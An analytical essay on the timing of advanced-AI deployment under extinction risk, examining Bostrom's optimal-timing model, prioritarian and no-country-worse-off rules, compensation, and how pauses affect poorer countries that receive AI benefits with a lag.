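Some philosophers think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, even after allowing for the greater value of a dollar to the poor. Nick Bostrom has applied this idea to the timing of advanced AI. The simplest version counts the welfare of people in the poorer bloc twice. The planner's cutoff then moves only slightly towards the poorer bloc's own, because that bloc already has most of the world's people. At a 20-year lag, the planner's cutoff falls from 2.8% to 2.6% or rises from 9.3% to 9.9%, depending on the value assumed for a life.

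Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*, use a more general formula. They transform each person's welfare before adding it up:

priority-weighted welfare = welfare^(1−p) / (1 − p)

The strength of priority, p, sets how much less an extra unit of welfare counts as a person becomes better off. A utilitarian sets p to zero and is indifferent between two worlds with the same total welfare, while a planner with a positive p prefers the more equal one. Adler and colleagues see this preference as an advantage, along with the formula's equal treatment of people born at different times. They try values of p from 0 to 3, with 1 as the central case, where the formula becomes a logarithm.

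The formula gives unreasonable results when extinction is a possible outcome. Suppose the planner applies it to each person's whole future welfare and counts extinction as zero. At p = 0.5, the formula takes the square root of welfare, and the cutoffs at a 20-year lag roughly halve, from 2.8% to 1.4% and from 9.3% to 4.8%. The planner is now more cautious about gambles in general, for rich and poor alike, and the cutoff can be lower than that of any single country. At p = 1, the formula takes the logarithm of welfare, which is minus infinity at zero, so the planner would refuse a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction whatever the gains. Adler and colleagues designed the formula for climate damage, which makes people poorer but doesn't reduce their welfare to zero. For decisions about extinction, a fixed extra weight on poorer people seems a more sensible way to give them priority. The size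 of that weight is a moral choice that data on people's spending can't settle.

### No country worse off

A planner could also refuse to trade one country's losses against another's gains. The world would then accept a risk only if every country expected to be better off with AI than without it, so the lowest national cutoff would apply to the whole world.

The rule resembles a principle from the debate about climate treaties. Posner and Weisbach (2013), in *International Paretianism*, argue that a treaty should leave no state that joins it worse off. They admit that this rules out nearly all the major proposals for a climate treaty, and urge commentators on climate justice to stop trying to use a treaty to redistribute wealth or right past wrongs. States join treaties because they expect to gain, so a treaty that ignores this won't be feasible. Lefkowitz, in *Political Feasibility and a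 Global Climate Treaty*, defends the principle on similar grounds, saying that states show extremely limited altruism towards foreigners.

The moral case for requiring that every country expects to gain is stronger for AI than for a treaty. A state can stay out of a treaty it dislikes but not out of a global catastrophe, so the requirement substitutes for asking its consent. The rule also avoids disputes over how to weight countries, because it doesn't compare welfare between them. The practical case is weaker for AI, because frontier economies can deploy it without other countries' agreement. The self-interest that Posner and Weisbach rely on therefore gives these economies little reason to follow the rule.

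The main fault of applying the lowest country's cutoff to the whole world is that it gives every country a veto, whatever its size. If the gains would never reach one small country, the world's cutoff is zero, even if billions of other people would benefit greatly. With many countries, the result depends far more on the longest lag than on the average. The rule also doesn't always protect the poor. Under one utility function, the frontier bloc has the lowest cutoff whenever the poorer bloc's lag is 41 years or less. With a 20-year lag, the rule would hold the risk at 4.9%, although the poorer bloc would accept 11%. A poor country with good prospects would have to forgo faster growth because rich people had less to gain.

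The rule also depends on what counts as the starting point. If countries have a right to be free of the danger, the frontier must not deploy until it has made the late countries better off. If the frontier has a right to deploy, stopping it makes it worse off, and the late countries would have to pay it to wait. Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026), in *Coase Meets Negishi*, show that welfare weights in climate models correspond to choices of this kind, from a right to pollute to a right to be free of pollution. Lefkowitz considers the objection that poor states would reject any treaty that made them pay rich ones, because it would ignore or deepen the injustice they have suffered. The objection would apply at least as strongly to a country that had to pay to be safe from AI.

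### If the frontier paid

Actual compensation would bring the national cutoffs closer together. Suppose v is the same everywhere and the frontier bloc raises the poorer bloc's consumption by 23% in each year of a 20-year wait. The poorer bloc's cutoff would rise from 2.3% to 3%, and the frontier's would fall from 4.9% to about 4.5%, so both would accept a 3% risk. But the payments would take 23% of the frontier's consumption at the start, and their share would fall below 5% by year 20 as the frontier got richer.

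*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) finds a similar role for transfers between the owners of AI and ordinary households. In its model, a household that can't insure itself against AI halving its consumption may veto a development that would benefit society. A transfer of 30% of the owners' surplus leaves the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even though more than a quarter of the money is lost in the transfer.

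Compensation could also take forms other than money. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, consider sharing computing power and data, and widening access to advanced models. These measures could shorten the lag itself, but they might spread dangerous capabilities or intensify competition between developers. If so, they would raise the actual risk as well as the cutoff.

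## What a delay implies for when to deploy advanced AI

The calculations so far compared deploying AI today, at a fixed risk, with never deploying it. Developers and governments can also wait while researchers make the systems safer. Waiting lowers the risk for every country but postpones the gains, and some countries lose more from the postponement than others.

### The case for a short wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the safety progress that a delay allows against the deaths that happen during it. He counts only people already alive, not future generations, whose interests could justify a much longer wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

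His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. After a successful launch, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases expected lifespan when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the highest acceptable risk is 97%. If AI added 20 years of life instead, it would be 33%.

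Since the choice is rarely between now and never, Bostrom also works out the best launch date. Expected years of life, if the launch comes in year t, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the years they live afterwards, if they survive until then and the launch succeeds. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before the launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after it. P(t) is the risk at launch, which falls at a constant rate s as safety improves. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

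P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, P*, the risk above which waiting is justified, is 18.6%. A 5% risk would justify launching at once, a 20% risk would justify waiting eight months, and a 50% risk would justify waiting nine years.

In a more detailed version of Bostrom's model, safety improves fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can finally test the actual system. The best time to pause is therefore usually at that point, for a few months to a few years. Bostrom's phrase for this, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means developing the system quickly and then taking time before fully deploying it.

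These waits are probably too short, even on his own terms. A constant death rate of 1/40 gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it implies that 200 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. His own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so a short pause would lead to about a third as many deaths as in his model. With a death rate of 0.8%, P* falls from 18.6% to about 6%. The rate would rise as today's population aged, but a starting risk of 20% would still justify waiting most of a decade instead of eight months.

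### The old, the sick and the poor

Bostrom discusses how the best launch date differs between people. Old and sick people may die during a pause, and poor people have less to lose and more to gain, so all three groups should prefer an earlier launch. A planner who gives priority to the worse off should also choose a shorter wait for the world as a whole.

He concludes that people in poorer countries can still expect to die sooner than people in richer ones, despite the objection that their populations are younger and so might have more years left and be better able to wait. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap in remaining years between people already alive is smaller, but it still favors the richer countries.

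This argument assumes that the gains reach the poor soon after the launch, as do all of Bostrom's models, in which everyone's death rate falls on launch day. He acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but says such questions "fall outside the scope" of the paper. He also doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, since new medicines need trials and then time to reach people worldwide. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, but treatments would still have to reach people through the clinics and supply chains that have delayed earlier medicines.

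A lag changes who should want an early launch. An 80-year-old in a frontier economy may gain centuries of life from one, but an 80-year-old in a country 20 years behind will almost certainly die before the gains arrive. The second person would take on the risk without any benefit, so the best launch date for them is as late as possible.

### Adding a lag to Bostrom's model

Suppose that people in a poorer country face the whole risk at launch but keep dying at the old rate for another D years. In Bostrom's formula, the 1,400 years that follow a successful launch become

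(1 − e^(−m₀D)) / m₀ + 1,400 × e^(−m₀D)

With a 20-year lag, this is 865 years, because 39% of the people alive at launch die before the gains arrive. The table compares a country with no lag to one with a 20-year lag in three versions of the model. Safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year.

| Version of the model | Cutoff if the alternative is never, no lag | Cutoff, 20-year lag | Risk at which to launch, no lag | Risk at which to launch, 20-year lag |
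|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 97% | 95% | 18.6% | 18.3% |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 44% | 21% | 15.1% | 7.1% |
| 3% discounting, and life is twice as good after the gains arrive | 72% | 46% | 24.7% | 15.9% |

Without discounting, the lag hardly matters. A year's pause makes 2.5% of people miss the gains whether those gains come at launch or 20 years later, and centuries of extra life are worth waiting for. With discounting, the gains are worth much less by the time they arrive, so the poorer country should wait for the risk to fall further. If the risk starts at 20% and life gets longer but no better, the best wait rises from 2.6 years to almost ten.

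### When a pause costs a full year

The loss from a pause depends on what determines when the gains arrive. If a poorer country trails the frontier by a fixed number of years, each year of pause delays its gains by a year.

Suppose that 800,000 people die each year in a country of 100 million, and that AI medicine would prevent half of those deaths starting 20 years after launch. A five-year pause before launch lowers the risk of catastrophe from 4% to 2.4%, which saves 1.6% of the population in expectation, or 1.6 million lives. The pause also delays the medicine by five years, during which 2 million people die whom it would have saved. The losses and gains are roughly equal, and the pause does slightly better if those killed in a catastrophe would have had more years ahead of them than those the medicine saves.

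### When a pause costs nothing

In the other case, the country's own power supply, skills or finance set the date. Suppose the same country could use AI medicine ten years after launch, but won't have enough working clinics until year 20. If the launch happens today, the medicine is ready in year 10 but can't be widely used until year 20. After a five-year pause, the medicine is ready in year 15 and people still get it in year 20, so the pause saves 1.6 million lives in expectation and causes no deaths through delay. After a 12-year pause, the medicine wouldn't be ready until year 22, which would delay the gains by two years.

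The same distinction applies in Jones's model, with a curvature of 2. The table shows the best length of pause from each country's point of view if the risk starts at 4% and falls by a tenth each year.

| Country | Only incomes improve | Incomes improve and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier economy | 11 years | No pause |
| Always 10 years behind | 16 years | No pause |
| Always 20 years behind | 20 years | 1 year |
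| Not ready until year 20, otherwise 10 years behind | 16 years | 10 years |

If AI raises only incomes, every country should want a long pause, because a frontier economy loses 0.7 units of welfare from the first year of waiting but gains 1.7 from the lower and later risk. The country that is always 20 years behind loses only 0.3. If AI also halves the death rate, waiting reduces welfare much more, and slack makes the biggest difference. The country with ten years of slack should want to use all ten. These results assume that safety improves steadily throughout the pause, which is optimistic for longer pauses.

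### Which case is closer to the truth

Real countries probably have some slack, though less than the bottom row assumes. Latham-Proença's formula supports a fixed distance from the frontier if a pause also stops machine costs from falling, because the date when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker then moves back everywhere. But if the poorer country's credit, power supply and engineering skills improve during the pause, it starts closer to the frontier when AI arrives. In Imam and Temple's data, countries take decades to leave the lowest productivity group, which suggests that such obstacles are often the ones that matter.

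AI might also remove the obstacles itself. If growth from AI pays for the power stations, or an AI model does the work of engineers the country lacks, postponing AI also postpones the country's readiness, and the slack shrinks or disappears. Cheaper imports would also reach a country without waiting for its clinics or its grid, so a pause would delay those gains by the full length of the pause.

Historical trends suggest that a pause would delay poorer countries' gains by slightly less than its own length. Newer technologies have spread faster, and in Comin and Mestieri's figures the gap in arrival between Western and other countries shrank by about 0.13 years for each year later that a technology was invented between 1900 and 1983. If that continued, a five-year pause would shorten a poorer country's lag by about eight months and delay its gains by a little over four years. But the gap in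 how intensively countries used new technologies widened, so a later start wouldn't necessarily mean larger gains.

The effect of a pause also depends on what a country does during it. Lenacapavir reached Africa within months of approval partly because planning had started beforehand. A government could create slack by spending a five-year pause training health workers and extending the grid, but it would have little if it waited for AI to arrive first.

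### Early and late pauses

A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system. It suggests that a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. A five-year pause would not delay the benefits for a country that can't use advanced AI for a decade anyway.

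An early halt, before any system could cause a catastrophe just by running, could also be easier on poorer countries because existing models could stay in use and keep spreading. According to the proposal, once such a system exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones. The Global South is about three years behind in using today's chatbots, and a pause in frontier development would give it time to catch up.

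In the 18-month scenario, where people have a 75% chance of losing control of AI, Gan also finds that a pause helps more the earlier it comes. A one-month pause at the start raises the chance of keeping control from 25% to about 28%, or to 32% if developers move their computing power into safety research. By month 16 a pause does more harm than good, because the models already in use are dangerous and a pause can prevent little further risk from new ones. Bostrom prefers a late pause because researchers learn more from a finished system, and Gan agrees that later is better if safety research becomes productive enough as models improve.

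In Gan's model, pausing also conflicts with spreading the benefits, because developers who used all their computing power during a pause to serve users would learn about safety at half the usual speed. Serving more people in poorer countries would therefore slow that learning. But all the pauses Gan considers fall within an 18-month period. A country with no slack would lose as many months as the pause lasted, while several years of slack would fully absorb a pause that short.

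The larger danger for a country that gets AI's benefits late is a pause that doesn't end. Bostrom worries that a temporary halt could become a permanent ban, especially under a strict global agreement that leaves nowhere for development to continue. Slack doesn't protect against that, and people in poor countries would lose the most from a ban if they had the most to gain from AI. A pause could also cause a recession, which would slow the growth that pays for power and clinics.

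### Learning from the first countries to adopt

Late adopters can learn from harms that occur elsewhere, at least those that don't kill everyone. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors that can adopt a technology whose dangers become clearer over time. In the model, the best path is gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up as society learns. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly. Unregulated firms adopt too fast when others bear some of the harm, and a single rule for all sectors helps but usually isn't enough.

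A country ten years behind the frontier can see which uses of AI led to fraud, unsafe medical advice or sudden job losses in countries that adopted it earlier, and adopt the other uses sooner. Some of the wait is therefore useful, and the lag does less net harm than the lost growth suggests.

Countries that adopt AI late can learn only so much from those that adopt it early. AI may cause harms in Ethiopian garment factories that it never caused in American offices, and job losses from automation abroad would reach Ethiopia whether or not it adopted AI itself. Nobody could learn from an extinction, and a complete pause, unlike gradual adoption, would give late adopters no experience of ordinary harms to learn from.

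### Who gains, and who decides

A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with the username smith sfu ca, asked why the paper's calculations assume that everyone gets a longer life. The commenter's reasons to doubt this include that therapies may spread late and that whole countries may be excluded. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours.

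A less extreme case shows how averages can mislead. If a fifth of the world's people lived for 1,400 years and the rest for 40, the average would be 312 years, and the cutoff based on it would be 87%. Four fifths of humanity would then face an 87% chance of death for no benefit, even though their own cutoff is zero.

Another commenter argued that Bostrom's simple model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as no worse than killing 97% of people to give the rest very long lives. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable, and that it ignores how the gains are distributed. He added that people who care about equality may object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. His later models add discounting and the declining value of extra years, but none has the benefits reach different countries at different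 times, so his answer doesn't resolve the problem of lags.

The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Since most people live outside the frontier economies, this would give a large say in the launch date to countries that expect to wait for the benefits. Häggström also doubts that people would accept anything like these risks for a chance to live to 1,000. He cares about future generations too, whom the calculation leaves out.

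Caring about future generations can make the best launch date much later. One commenter recalculated Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for those who come later. With a starting risk of 20% and moderate safety progress, the best launch date moved from eight months away to 11 years away, when the risk would be about 6%. Expected lifespan fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. A frontier economy could therefore give a country where the benefits arrive late a much safer launch by giving up a fairly small share of its people's life expectancy, at least under these assumptions about lifespan.

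Bostrom replied to critics of his approach that analysing the trade-offs doesn't settle who should make the decision. In defending his focus on people alive today, he also said that voters and governments "care relatively little about what happens to currently existing persons in other countries". If so, the launch date will depend on how long the benefits take to reach frontier countries, not on the longer delays elsewhere.

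In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that companies build advanced AI under a framework that encourages people and institutions around the world to own shares in them. Dividends could reach a country before it had the power supply or skills to use AI itself, which would shorten the wait for at least some of the income gains. But poor households have little to invest, so the shares would help poorer countries most if governments or donors bought them on their citizens' behalf.
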